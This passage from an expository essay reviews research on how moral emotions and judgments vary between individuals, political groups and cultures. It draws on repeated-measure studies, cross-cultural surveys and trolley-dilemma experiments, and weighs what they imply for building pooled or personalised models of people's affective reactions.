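The mechanism isn't clear either. Participants' own disgust rose by about the same amount whether the faces were disgusted or neutral (1.16 and 1.18 points out of 10), so the dilemmas may have caused the rise. Ong and colleagues suggest that a disgusted face changes how people think about others, perhaps by making it easier to dehumanise the person they would sacrifice. That might explain why sensitive people became more accepting, but it doesn't explain why less sensitive people became less accepting.

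### Liberals and conservatives

Much of the research on politics uses moral foundations theory, which Haidt and other psychologists developed. It sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and some versions add liberty. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) reports four studies, which ranged from ratings of abstract concerns to counts of words in sermons. They found that liberals relied more on care and fairness than on the other three, while conservatives relied on all five more equally.

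Hopp and colleagues (2023), in *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, looked for these concerns in the brain. They scanned 64 people rating how wrong various acts were. Some acts broke a moral rule, such as cheating on a test, while others broke only a social convention, such as drinking coffee with a spoon. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain*, all types of moral violation engaged a shared network, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction. It overlapped with regions people use to work out what others are thinking. People also took longer to rate moral violations than breaches of convention.

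Within the shared regions, the finer patterns of activity differed from one foundation to another. A machine-learning algorithm could use these patterns to identify which type of violation a person was judging. Liberals and conservatives also had different neural responses to the foundations.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to train a model on brain recordings, as Donoso proposes, but they leave out much of what the model would need. The algorithm identified the subject of a judgement, such as loyalty or care, but two people can both be thinking about loyalty while one is furious and the other hardly minds. The participants were also mostly young adults with links to a university, according to PsyPost's *New neuroscience research provides fascinating insights into the mystery of moral cognition*. Sixty-four such people may be enough to show that political differences exist,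 but not to measure how much of the variation in a whole country is political.

The political differences seem to be smaller for concrete scenarios than for abstract statements. In February 2022 the polling company YouGov showed 3,973 people in Britain and the United States pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. For example, one pair compared a man who lied about how many days he had taken off work with a man who left his dog out in the rain as a punishment. Across 74 such acts, the severity rankings of the left and the right correlated at 0.94 in Britain and 0.91 in the United States. The following year YouGov had Americans compare abstract statements about morality from a standard questionnaire, and the correlation between left and right was only 0.37.

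A learned affect model predicts reactions to scenarios, so the higher figures are more relevant to it. But they probably overstate the agreement, because the descriptions avoided openly political subjects and the correlations compare group averages, which hide disagreement within each group.

People may also react differently because they interpret the same act differently. *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (2026) uses twelve studies to argue that political disagreement often comes from different assumptions about who is vulnerable to harm. Liberals tend to think of some groups as especially vulnerable, while conservatives tend to see vulnerability as more evenly spread among individuals. Two people who get equally angry whenever they see a victim could therefore react differently to a story about a policeman and a protester. A universalist would call this a difference in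 appraisal.

*Moral “foundations” as the product of motivated social cognition* (Strupp-Levitsky, Noorbaloochi and colleagues, 2020) instead traces political differences to people's motives. It links concern about harm and fairness to empathy, and concern about loyalty, authority and purity to a need to reduce uncertainty and threat. If this is right, some apparent political differences are partly differences in personality, and data on how a person votes would improve a model's predictions less if the model already had a measure of that person's empathy.

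### Asking the same person again

A survey that asks each person only once can't show whether people hold firm opposing views or answer at random. If the question is which of two patients should get a kidney, answers would split about evenly in a town where everyone decides by tossing a coin, and also in a town where half the people firmly favour one patient and half the other. A personal model would be very useful in the second town but useless in the first.

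In *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), on the blog Imperfect Cognitions, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong report asking people about six sacrificial dilemmas twice, about a week apart, changing the characters' names the second time to make the stories harder to recognise. On average, 49% of ratings changed at least slightly, and 14% of verdicts changed, for example from "should act" to "shouldn't act". The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, so about a third of the variation among people on a given dilemma did not persist over the week.

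Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested the same people up to ten times in two weeks. Two groups, of 30 and 82 people, chose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 pairs, including six that appeared every time with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals were also consistent, giving their usual answer at least 99% of the time in the second group. When people disagreed with each other about a pair, individuals gave their less usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time.

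In one of the controversial pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they would be able to work. Choices in the second group of participants split 53% to 47%, but each person made their own more common choice 86% of the time on average. If everyone had chosen by tossing a coin, that figure would have been about 59%, because 20 tosses usually don't split evenly.

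The averages and standard deviations for the three controversial pairs imply that roughly 41% to 46% of the variation in choices came from people changing their answers. The rest, more than half, came from lasting differences between people. A model builder who had asked each participant only once would therefore have greatly overestimated how much there was to learn about each of them.

Accidental choices don't explain the changes, since participants in the second study had to confirm each choice and went back to correct it in fewer than 2% of cases. Their answers were less stable on pairs they found difficult or took longer over. If someone favours the older patient seven times in ten, her answers may accurately reflect that she finds the decision close, and a model could represent that by predicting a 70% chance that she favours that patient. Boerstler and colleagues also found that models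 trained on different sessions made significantly different predictions, so a model of a person can depend on the day she took the survey. A builder who retrains a model on someone's later answers has to decide whether that person has changed her mind or her answers are just varying, the problem that gives *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) its title.

Repeated questions can also show how many deaths a person will accept to save others. In *Interindividual neural differences in moral decision-making are mediated by alpha power* (Wolff, Gomez-Pilar and colleagues, 2019), participants saw how many people would die and how many would be saved in a dilemma like the footbridge case. Around the point where people changed their minds, the two numbers always added up to 12. Participants saw each combination ten times, so the researchers could find where each person switched from "yes" to "no". The most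 common switching point was around five deaths to save seven, but many participants switched earlier, some at around one death to save eleven. People also took longer to answer near their own switching point (902 milliseconds against 763). A pooled model would have to predict that hesitation at the same numbers for everyone.

### What knowing the person could add

As an invented example of how much these differences could matter, suppose researchers collected many people's distress ratings for many scenarios and divided the variation using the reaction equation. The scenario accounts for 30% of the variation, the group for 3% and the person for 12%. The group-by-scenario effect accounts for 10%, the person-by-scenario effect for 25% and noise for the remaining 20%.

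The best possible model captures every effect it has information about. The correlation between its predictions and people's actual ratings is then the square root of the share of variation those effects explain:

| What the model knows | Share it can explain | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario | 30% | 0.55 |
| The scenario and the group | 30% + 3% + 10% = 43% | 0.66 |
| The scenario, the group and the person | 43% + 12% + 25% = 80% | 0.89 |

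A pooled model could not score above 0.55 on these scenarios, however much data or computing power it had, because the rest of the variation depends on who is reacting.

The correlations also reflect differences in people's general level of distress, which don't affect how a person ranks scenarios. If the effects are normally distributed, the best pooled model would put two random scenarios in the right order for a person about 74% of the time, judged by her lasting reactions. Accounting for her group would raise this to 79%, so most of the pooled model's ordering mistakes would remain.

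The 0.89 is harder to reach than it looks in the table. The model has to predict a person's reaction to a scenario she hasn't seen, so it must infer her person-by-scenario effect from her reactions to other scenarios. If it learned only that she tends to be more upset than others, it could explain 55% of the variation and reach a correlation of 0.74. To do better, it would have to find patterns in her reactions, such as being unusually upset by cruelty to animals and unusually calm about insults to the flag.

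Separating the last two shares, 25% and 20%, requires repeated ratings. If a woman rates a scenario 8 when everything else known about her suggests a 6, only asking her again can show whether the extra two points are lasting or due to her mood that day.

With many people and scenarios, researchers can estimate the noise by subtracting one of each person's two ratings of a scenario from the other. The lasting effects are the same in both ratings, so they cancel, and the variance of the differences is twice the variance of the noise. In the example, the differences would have a variance of 40, so the noise variance is 20. Subtracting that from the combined 45 leaves 25 for the person-by-scenario effect. Without second ratings, the researchers would know only that the two variances add up to 45, and the ceiling for a personal model could be anywhere from 0.74 to 1.

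If people give the second rating too soon, they will remember the first, and the noise will look smaller than it is. If they give it a year later, some will have changed their minds for good reasons, and the same subtraction will count those changes as noise.

### Published figures beside the example

The invented shares can be compared with some published results on how much people disagree about a single scenario. In the example, differences between ratings of the same scenario make up 70 of the 100 points of variation. Of those 70 points, 20 are noise and 13 depend on the group.

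| Share of the disagreement about one item | Invented example | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 29% | About 34% for sacrificial dilemmas (Imperfect Cognitions); roughly 41–46% for controversial kidney choices (Boerstler and colleagues) |
| Group | 19% | At most 6.2% for any one demographic trait, for offensive text (Wang and colleagues) |

Real data probably contain somewhat more noise than the example. If noise made up 45% of the disagreement, the ceiling for a personal model would fall from 0.89 to 0.83, still far above the pooled model's 0.55. Using the published figure for groups makes a bigger difference. If a person's group explained only 6.2% of the disagreement, knowing it would raise the ceiling from 0.55 to 0.59 instead of 0.66. So within one society, a builder would probably gain much more from a person's own answers than from their sex, age or vote. But these figures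 come from verdicts and ratings of offence, and the shares could be different for emotional reactions to moral scenarios.

The scenario's share of the variation is hardest to estimate because it depends on which scenarios the researchers choose. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* describes the same problem in ratings of face photographs. People agreed more in their ratings when the faces were more varied. Shared views explained more of the variation than personal ones when people rated how masculine a face was, but less when they rated how trustworthy it looked.

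Suppose the builder in the example adds some acts that delight almost everyone and some that horrify almost everyone, so that the variance due to the scenario rises from 30 to 120 while everything else stays the same. The pooled model's ceiling rises from 0.55 to 0.79, though the model is no better at predicting anyone's reaction to the original scenarios. A builder could therefore make one model for everyone look successful by testing it mostly on scenarios that almost everyone reacts to in the same way.

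The published study closest to the example is *A variance component analysis of the moral circle*. It divides the variation in how much moral concern 836 people in the Netherlands, the United States, Britain and Australia had for different beings into effects of the being, the person judging it and the combination of the two. All three effects were substantial, so people differed both in how much concern they had overall and in which beings they had it for. The study found few differences between the countries, but all four are rich and Western, and a wider range of societies might differ more.

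## How much societies differ

Researchers have compared a wider range of societies than the moral-circle study did, and found that people can differ in which acts provoke an emotion, as Indians and Americans do over shoes in a parent's home. People can also differ in how strong the emotion is and what they think should follow. Two people who are equally angry at a queue-jumper may still disagree about whether to tell him off.

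The reaction equation includes differences in which acts provoke an emotion in the group-by-scenario effect GS, and general differences in the strength of the emotion in the group effect G. It doesn't include what people think should follow from the emotion, because that concerns the step from a feeling to a verdict.

### Anger and disgust in 56 societies

In *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures*, Andersson, Vartanova and colleagues (2024) examined how feelings lead to judgments among 17,774 participants in 56 societies. The participants considered five violations of social norms. In four of them, someone sings in a library, sleeps in a restaurant, reads a newspaper at the cinema or wears headphones to hear music during a funeral. In the fifth, an animation, one character uses up a resource that a group shares.

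After each breach, participants ticked whichever of nine emotions they felt, such as "angry", "disgusted", "sad" or "satisfied". They then rated, on a six-point scale, how appropriate it would be to confront, ostracise or gossip about the offender. The breaches were mild violations of convention and involved no choice between two terrible options, so the results may not apply to the footbridge dilemma.

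People who felt angry or disgusted tended to rate confrontation and ostracism as more appropriate, and gossip as slightly more appropriate. Sadness and fear had much weaker links with these ratings. A model that predicted only how unpleasant a breach felt would therefore miss much of what matters for predicting them. Anger and disgust were also only weakly correlated with each other, at 0.22 on average.

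The researchers then estimated the effects of anger and disgust separately in each country:

| Response to the offender | Anger made it seem more appropriate | Disgust made it seem more appropriate | Which emotion had the larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontation | 56 of 56 countries | 56 of 56 countries | Anger in 54, disgust in 2 |
| Ostracism | 56 of 56 countries | 55 of 56 countries | Anger in 24, disgust in 32 |

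The study measured feelings and ratings together, so it can't show which caused which. The pattern was unusually consistent for a psychology result. Some national samples had as few as 45 people, so chance alone might have reversed it in a few more countries. The study gives only weak support to the popular idea that anger makes people attack while disgust makes them avoid, because anger predicted ostracism nearly as well as disgust did.

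The size of these effects varied by country. Andersson and colleagues had predicted that feelings would matter more where people value individual autonomy, reasoning that people who rely less on tradition and religion for guidance on how to behave have to rely more on themselves. Four of the researchers wrote down this prediction before they had access to the data.

To measure autonomy, they had participants choose up to five important qualities for a child from a list of ten. "Independence" and "determination" each added a point, while "obedience" and "religious faith" each took one away. The researchers then let the effect of an emotion depend on these scores. Leaving out the control variables, their model amounts to

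effect of anger on the rating = b₀ + b₁ × own autonomy + b₂ × country's autonomy

with both autonomy scores in standard deviations from the average. As an invented example, let b₀ be 0.40, b₁ 0.03 and b₂ 0.05. For someone one standard deviation above average on both scores, anger goes with a rating 0.48 standard deviations higher. For someone one standard deviation below average on both, the figure is 0.32. Anger points the same way for both people, but it is a better guide to the first person's verdict.

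The real estimates of b₁ and b₂ were consistently positive for both emotions, although a few were too imprecise to rule out zero. Individuals' own values mattered as well as their countries', which is reassuring because countries that value autonomy also tend to differ from others in wealth, schooling and much else. The main analysis also adjusted for national income and education.

An unplanned analysis measured how much of the variation in 25 ratings the nine emotions together explained in each country. A country's average across the ratings correlated at 0.63 with its autonomy score, so autonomy statistically accounts for about 40% of the variation in that average between countries. This result is less secure than the planned ones, and chance could have inflated the averages for the countries with the smallest samples. Nine predictors with no real effect would appear to explain about 20%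 of the variation among 45 people, but only 3% among 292, the median sample size.

"Autonomy" may also be a slightly misleading name for what matters here. Rejecting obedience correlated with the influence of emotions at 0.67, more strongly than the whole index did, while valuing determination correlated at only 0.23. The countries that score high on the index also don't follow the usual division between an individualist West and a collectivist East. Of the countries in this study, the ten that score highest in the World Values Survey, a large international poll, include Japan, South Korea and China alongside Iceland and Sweden. The ten lowest include Nigeria, Kenya and Mexico.

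The explanation is less certain than the pattern. Andersson and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what a religious authority would say about singing in a library. The tick boxes also recorded whether people felt angry but not how angry they were. If people in high-autonomy countries ticked "angry" only when they were furious, anger would seem to affect moral judgement more there even if feelings influenced judgement in the same way everywhere. The result is also hard to reconcile with Haidt, Koller and Dias's finding that being bothered poorly predicted moral judgement among Philadelphia students, though that study used very different stories and questions.

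### Same act, different emotion

The tick-box study provides a lot of evidence about how people get from a feeling to a verdict, but little about whether the same act provokes the same feeling in different societies. The available studies comparing those feelings are much smaller.

An, Marks and Trafimow (2016), in *Affect, Emotion, and Cross-Cultural Differences in Moral Attributions*, asked 39 American and 33 South Korean students how much anger, disgust, fear and sadness they felt at four kinds of wrongdoing, from 1 to 7. The averages for anger and sadness were:

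| Wrongdoing | Anger, US | Anger, Korea | Sadness, US | Sadness, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty | 4.49 | 3.30 | 3.82 | 2.30 |
| Disloyalty | 4.69 | 3.55 | 4.26 | 2.45 |
| Unfriendliness | 3.49 | 3.70 | 3.74 | 3.09 |
| Lack of charity | 3.15 | 2.15 | 3.15 | 2.52 |

Koreans reported less negative emotion overall than Americans in response to dishonesty and disloyalty. The two groups did not differ significantly overall in their responses to unfriendliness and lack of charity, so Koreans were not simply reporting weaker feelings about everything.

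Dishonesty angered Americans more than unfriendliness did, by 1.0 points, but unfriendliness angered Koreans more, by 0.4 points. A pooled model can't capture this kind of reversal, though with only 33 Koreans, the 0.4-point gap could easily be chance.

The students also picked the emotion they felt most strongly. For unfriendliness, 18 of the 33 Koreans picked anger, while 18 of the 39 Americans picked sadness.

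The two groups also differed in how many bad acts would ruin their good opinion of someone. Americans said about two acts of dishonesty or disloyalty, or three of unfriendliness or meanness. Koreans said about three of either kind. An and colleagues think Koreans wait for more information before they judge a person's character. The Korean students were also five years older on average, and 61% of them were men, compared with 31% of the Americans. The researchers found no sex differences, but a study this small could easily miss them.

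What prompts compassion may also vary from place to place. In *Cultural Differences in Donation Decision-Making* (Wang, Tang and Wang, 2015), 208 Chinese and 163 American students read about either one child or eight children with leukaemia from their own country. Half the students also saw the children's names, ages and photographs. The students then rated their sympathy and distress from 1 to 7, and said how much of an imaginary 100 yuan or 100 dollars they would give towards medicine.

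Earlier research, mostly in the West, had found that people often care more about one identifiable victim than about an anonymous one. The American students followed this pattern. Their average sympathy was 6.05 for a single child whose name and face they knew and 4.90 for one they knew nothing about. The Chinese students felt almost the same sympathy for the identified child (4.07) as for the anonymous one (4.16), but they felt much more for eight children, whether identified (5.86) or anonymous (5.56). The amount they would give also rose, from about 29 yuan for one child to 54 for eight.

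On these figures, a charity choosing between a poster of one named child and a poster of eight anonymous children would do slightly better with the first in the United States (6.05 against 5.67) and much better with the second in China (4.07 against 5.56). This difference between the countries was only just statistically significant for sympathy and fell just short of significance for donations, so I would want to see it again in larger samples before building a model on it.

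In both countries, people who felt more sympathy offered more money (correlations of 0.50 in the United States and 0.36 in China). But the Chinese students still gave more to the group after Wang and colleagues adjusted for sympathy and distress. The researchers suggest that a sense of duty also motivated the students. A model of the students' feelings would not have accounted for that part of their generosity.

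### Discomfort in Britain, Spain and China

A fair test of how strongly people react needs acts that they consider equally bad. Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions*, used three: damaging street furniture, dropping litter and jumping a queue. Their 398 participants, whom they recruited online, thought these acts almost equally uncivil in all three countries. Their discomfort at seeing them was another matter:

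| Average rating | Britain | Spain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncivil the act is (1–7) | 6.19 | 6.23 | 6.27 |
| How uncomfortable it is to see (1–7) | 4.99 | 5.55 | 6.01 |
| How immoral the person is (1–7) | 5.56 | 5.63 | 5.96 |
| Would express disapproval (1–9) | 5.65 | 6.15 | 6.11 |

A model that inferred discomfort from how uncivil people considered an act would predict about the same discomfort everywhere, so it would miss the one-point difference between Britain and China. This is a problem for the universalist view, which holds that the same appraisal should lead to the same feeling, unless some other appraisal explains the difference. One candidate is how much people think a stranger's litter is their business.

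The countries ranked differently depending on the reaction. Spaniards felt less discomfort than the Chinese but were as ready to express disapproval. They were also the harshest when rating on a slider how "evolved" the offender was. The researchers had expected all these reactions to be stronger in more collectivist countries, with Spain in the middle.

Chen-Xia and colleagues conclude that discomfort, and not collectivism directly, leads people to see the offender as immoral. But Chinese participants rated the offender 0.33 points more immoral than Spanish participants did, and discomfort accounted for only 0.14 of those points. Participants also rated their discomfort and the offender's immorality in the same sitting, so thinking the offender immoral might have made them uncomfortable, rather than the other way round.

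### Anger, shame and hitting back

Some psychologists divide societies into dignity, face and honour cultures. In a dignity culture, people think of their worth as their own and leave wrongdoers to the law. In a face culture, worth depends on meeting one's obligations within a hierarchy, and people try to preserve harmony. In an honour culture, worth depends on a reputation that a person must be ready to defend. *Perceptions of Emotional Functionality* (Maitner, DeCoster and colleagues, 2022) used this scheme to predict how anger and shame would differ across eleven countries.

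One study showed people a cartoon in which four triangles take turns collecting pellets from a shared pile until one takes everything that is left. Participants rated how angry and ashamed they expected the next triangle to be when it found the pile empty, and judged what it should do. Because the characters have no nationality, the cartoon avoids some of the problems of translated stories. But participants predicted the victim's feelings rather than reporting their own.

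In the first study, with 1,589 people in ten of the countries, the averages on a scale from 1 to 7 were:

| Type of culture | Expected anger | Expected shame | Increase in support for physical retaliation with expected shame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity (Netherlands, UK, US) | 5.40 | 3.61 | 0.09 |
| Face (China, Japan, Singapore) | 4.88 | 3.25 | 0.50 |
| Honour (Brazil, Poland, Russia, UAE) | 5.09 | 3.48 | 0.18 |

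(The last column gives the change in points for each standard deviation of expected shame.)

People in dignity cultures expected the most shame as well as the most anger, although the researchers had predicted more shame in face and honour cultures. A second study, with 2,020 people, had the same result. In every type of culture, people expected more anger than shame, and thought it best for the victim to tell others, second best to report the thief, and third best to take the pellets back. The more anger they expected, the more they thought the victim should do each of these.

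The link between shame and physical retaliation did vary between cultures. It was strongest in face cultures, where the researchers had expected shame to make people withdraw. It was also statistically significant in honour cultures (0.18) but not in dignity cultures (0.09), though the difference between those two could easily be due to chance. Maitner and colleagues found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they advise caution about them.

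People everywhere gave physical retaliation little support, with averages between 2.07 and 2.44. Cultures differed most clearly in how they compared it with doing nothing. In the second study, people in dignity cultures thought it was fairer for the victim to do nothing (4.80) than to retaliate (4.34), while people in honour cultures thought it was fairer to retaliate (4.83) than to do nothing (4.21). A model that learned what people everywhere think the victim should do first would do well on these data, but it would be bad at predicting which of two unpopular responses they find less objectionable. In a real quarrel, those two responses may be the only ones left.

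### What the trolley studies measured

The largest cross-cultural studies of moral scenarios use dilemmas and measured people's verdicts, not their emotions. Even so, people often cite them as evidence of how moral feelings differ around the world.

In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues published the country results of the Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars that had collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Overall, respondents preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied by country, and the researchers sorted countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan and Taiwan. Respondents chose whom the car should spare but weren't asked how they felt about it.

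Two years later Awad and colleagues reported the answers of 70,000 people in 42 countries to three trolley problems. Overall, 81% accepted the switch, 72% a "loop" version, and 51% the footbridge push. In the loop version, the side track leads back to the five workmen, so the trolley stops only because it hits the one man. The order was the same across countries, but acceptance varied a good deal. People were less willing to sacrifice someone in countries where it is hard to find new friends and partners. The researchers suggest that refusing to sacrifice a person is a way to show others that one can be trusted, which matters more to people who can't easily replace their friends.

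Bago and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated Greene's experiments on personal force in 45 countries. Four of their dilemmas separate the use of force from the use of a death as a means:

| | The death is a side effect | The death is the means of saving the five |
|---|---|---|
| No personal force | Pulling the switch | Pulling the switch on the loop |
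| Personal force | Knocking a man off a footbridge while running to a switch | Pushing a man off the footbridge |

Bago and colleagues found that personal force made an act less acceptable in the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. In the Western group, it mattered more when the death was the means of saving others, as Greene had found, but the evidence for this in the other two groups was inconclusive. Individualism and collectivism were not strongly associated with people's verdicts. For each dilemma, the study asked people whether the act was morally acceptable, how acceptable it was from 1 to 9, and why, but did not ask about their emotions.

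The trolley studies are of limited use for building a learned affect model, because two countries might accept the footbridge push equally often while people in one are horrified and people in the other are merely sad. Horne and Powell found almost no correlation between individuals' feelings and verdicts on such dilemmas, so there is little reason to assume that a national average of one predicts the other.

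The smaller dilemma studies also show no simple divide between East and West. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser, 2016) cites figures in which 81% of Americans accepted killing one person to save five in the classic trolley problem, compared with 63% of Russians and 52% of Chinese. That suggests people in collectivist countries are more reluctant. But in *What shall I do?* (Bart, Sharavdorj and colleagues, 2024), Mongolian students were more willing than students in Austria to sacrifice someone as a means of saving others. The researchers point to Mongolia's nomadic history, in which people survived by helping one another. However, the study compared only two countries, so almost any difference between them could be the reason.

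Both groups were still less willing to kill someone as a means than as a side effect, but they reacted differently to danger to themselves. The students in Austria were more willing to sacrifice someone as a means if their own lives were also at risk. The Mongolians were less willing to cause a death as a side effect if their own lives were at risk, perhaps because they thought it selfish to save themselves that way.

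People can also judge a wrong equally bad while disagreeing about its cause. Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, stopped people on the streets of Seoul and Los Angeles and described six wrongs to them, including theft, wife-beating and spreading a false rumour. People in Seoul put more of the blame on the situation, and people in Los Angeles put more on the offender's character. Yet both groups rated the wrongs almost equally bad, with averages of 2.01 in Seoul and 1.98 in Los Angeles on a scale from 1 ("extremely bad") to 9 ("extremely good").

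Seoul and Los Angeles did differ when the researchers set the same acts in a distant society. People in both cities judged the acts less harshly, but those in Seoul softened their judgments more (2.61 against 2.23). Someone who tested a model only on the original six stories would have concluded that the two cities did not need separate treatment.

### What a national average says about one person

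Psychologists often express the gap between two averages as a standardised difference, d, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation within each group. Suppose people in one country are more upset by a scenario than people in another, with d = 0.3. If ratings in both countries follow normal distributions with the same spread, the share of the two curves that overlaps is

overlap = 2 × Φ(−d/2)

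where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Half of 0.3 is 0.15, and about 44% of a normal distribution lies more than 0.15 standard deviations below its average. Doubling that gives an overlap of 88%.

A random person from the more upset country has a 58% chance, given by Φ(d/√2), of being more upset than a random person from the other. If the two countries had equal populations, nationality would account for about 2% of the variation in how upset people are.

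The same formulas give a rough idea of how large the differences in this section's smaller studies are:

| Comparison | d | Overlap | Chance of guessing correctly which of two people has the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.30 | 88% | 58% |
| Wrongness of six acts, Seoul and Los Angeles | 0.05 | 98% | 51% |
| Discomfort at incivility, China and Spain | 0.44 | 83% | 62% |
| Discomfort at incivility, China and Britain | 0.88 | 66% | 73% |
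| Sadness at disloyalty, United States and Korea | 1.0 | 62% | 76% |

Most psychologists would call the last two differences large, but a model that used nationality to guess which of two people would be sadder about disloyalty would still be wrong about a quarter of the time. The figures are approximate because real ratings don't follow a perfect normal curve. In the incivility study, for example, British ratings of discomfort were more spread out than Chinese ratings, which were bunched near the top of the scale.

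Small differences between averages matter more at the extremes. With d = 0.3, about 2.3% of people in the less upset country are more than two standard deviations above that country's average. In the other country, 4.5% of people exceed that same level, nearly twice as many. A filter meant to block only what people find unbearable could therefore need a different setting in each country, even though the two populations are mostly alike.

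Arutyunova and colleagues found wide variation in moral judgments within countries. They had 327 Russians and 332 people from Western English-speaking countries rate 30 dilemmas, then averaged each person's ratings. On average, Russians were less accepting of sacrifice than the other group, women less than men, and older people less than younger ones. Culture explained about 3% of the variation in these averages, age group another 3% and sex 2%. All three and their combinations explained 12%, and the remaining 88% was variation among people of the same culture, age group and sex. The ratings measure verdicts rather than feelings, but they suggest that nationality may reveal little about how a person responds to a dilemma.

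### Students, websites and city streets

National averages also depend on who was sampled. In the 56-society study, 80% of participants were students, 66% were women, and the average age was 25. The researchers recruited mainly in large cities. Most Moral Machine respondents were young men with some college education who had found a website about self-driving cars. The Korean, Mongolian and Chinese students in the emotion and dilemma studies may have more in common with American students than with older people in their own countries.

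Samples of students can hide a difference between countries. As an invented example, suppose students make up 10% of adults in each of two countries, and their average rating of distress at a scenario is 3 in both. Everyone else averages 3.5 in the first country and 5.5 in the second. A study of students would find no difference, but the true national averages are 3.45 and 5.25. The gap Haidt, Koller and Dias found between students and poorer adults suggests this is a realistic worry.

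The makeup of the samples can also create an apparent difference between societies. In Arutyunova and colleagues' data, 73% of the Russians were women, compared with 42% of the Westerners. Because women were generally less accepting of sacrifice, comparing the two averages directly would have exaggerated the effect of being Russian. The researchers adjusted for sex and age, but statistical adjustment can't supply the views of people who weren't surveyed, such as a Mongolian herder without an internet connection.

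Sample labels can also be imprecise. Of the 74 students in Bart and colleagues' Austrian group, 35 were German and five came from South Tyrol in Italy. Psychologists usually class the United States as a dignity culture, though some describe parts of it as honour cultures. Maitner and colleagues repeated their analysis without the Americans and reached the same conclusions. But a conditional model with a single setting for "American" would treat all parts of the country alike.

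Asking people directly about the relevant value avoids some of this. In the 56-society study, individuals who valued autonomy more tended to show a stronger link between their emotions and their verdicts, even after the researchers accounted for their country's average. The study measured how much people valued autonomy with one question about what children should learn. A model builder deciding how much weight to give a particular Nigerian's anger would benefit from knowing her answer as well as her nationality, since she may be nothing like the average Nigerian.

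## Whether an emotion rating means the same thing everywhere

Emotion ratings are useful for comparing people only if they use the scale in the same way. In the incivility study by Chen-Xia and colleagues, Chinese participants reported about one point more discomfort than British participants on a seven-point scale. The Chinese participants may have felt worse, they may have been more willing to use the top of the scale, or "uncomfortable" may not mean quite the same thing in each language. Similar scores raise the same problem, because two groups can give the same rating to different feelings.

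### Equal feelings, unequal scores

Psychologists describe the link between a feeling and a rating with a simple equation:

score = intercept + loading × feeling + noise

The intercept is the score a person gives when she feels nothing, and the loading is how much her score rises when the feeling rises by one point. As an invented example, suppose two groups both feel anger of 4 at the same scenario but report it differently:

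| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.5 | 0 |
| Loading | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Score when anger is 4 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Anger behind a score of 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Group A reports 1.3 points more anger, but 0.5 of those points come from the intercept and 0.8 from the loading, so none of the gap reflects a difference in anger. Groups with equal ratings can also differ in anger. In the last row, both groups report 3.5, but group B is about 1.4 points angrier. A filter that blocks any text scoring above 4 would protect group A once its anger passed 3.5, but would protect group B only once its anger passed 5.

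Measurement invariance, the condition that rules this out, has three levels. Configural invariance means the same questions go together in every group. If "resentful" goes with anger in one country and with sadness in another, a total score for anger doesn't measure the same thing in both. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and lets researchers compare how much angrier one scenario makes people than another. To compare average anger between countries, they need scalar invariance, which also requires equal intercepts. The two groups in the example have neither equal loadings nor equal intercepts.

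In the reaction equation, a difference in intercepts looks like a group effect G. A difference in loadings looks partly like a group-by-scenario effect GS, because the gap between the groups grows as the feeling gets stronger. Neither can change the order in which a group ranks scenarios, or the correlation between two sets of its average ratings. Such differences are therefore unlikely to explain the link between shame and local opinion in Sznycer and colleagues' communities, or their finding that Americans and Indians ranked the will and the remark on skin in opposite orders. They could much more easily explain the gap in discomfort between Britain and China.

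### Words without exact equivalents

*Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) compared emotion words in 2,474 spoken languages. It examined colexification, the use of one word for two concepts. *From Text to Thought* gives the examples of English "funny", which means both humorous and odd, and Russian *ruka*, which means both arm and hand. Speakers often think of concepts that share a word as similar, so researchers can use shared words to estimate how close two emotions are in a language.

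Persian uses one word for both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, uses one for both grief and anxiety. A rating of "grief" might therefore include some regret for Persian speakers and some anxiety for speakers of that dialect. Jackson and colleagues found that the patterns of which emotions share a word varied significantly between language families, and that geographically closer families had more similar patterns. But they also found that every family distinguished emotions mainly by how pleasant they are and how much they activate the body.

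That suggests valence and arousal are safer to compare across languages than "shame" or "grief", though they can't distinguish anger from fear. But the evidence comes from vocabulary, and people can feel distinctions that their language doesn't name. English speakers, for example, use "funny" for both amusing and strange things, but can easily tell the two apart.

Myyry, Helkama and colleagues (2021), in *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries*, point out that the usual translation of "shame" is closer to embarrassment in some languages and closer to guilt in others. This could explain part of the reported difference between collectivist cultures that emphasise shame and individualist ones that emphasise guilt. Researchers often check a translated questionnaire by having a second translator translate it back into the original language. This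 catches mistakes, but a word closer to embarrassment can still be translated back as "shame".

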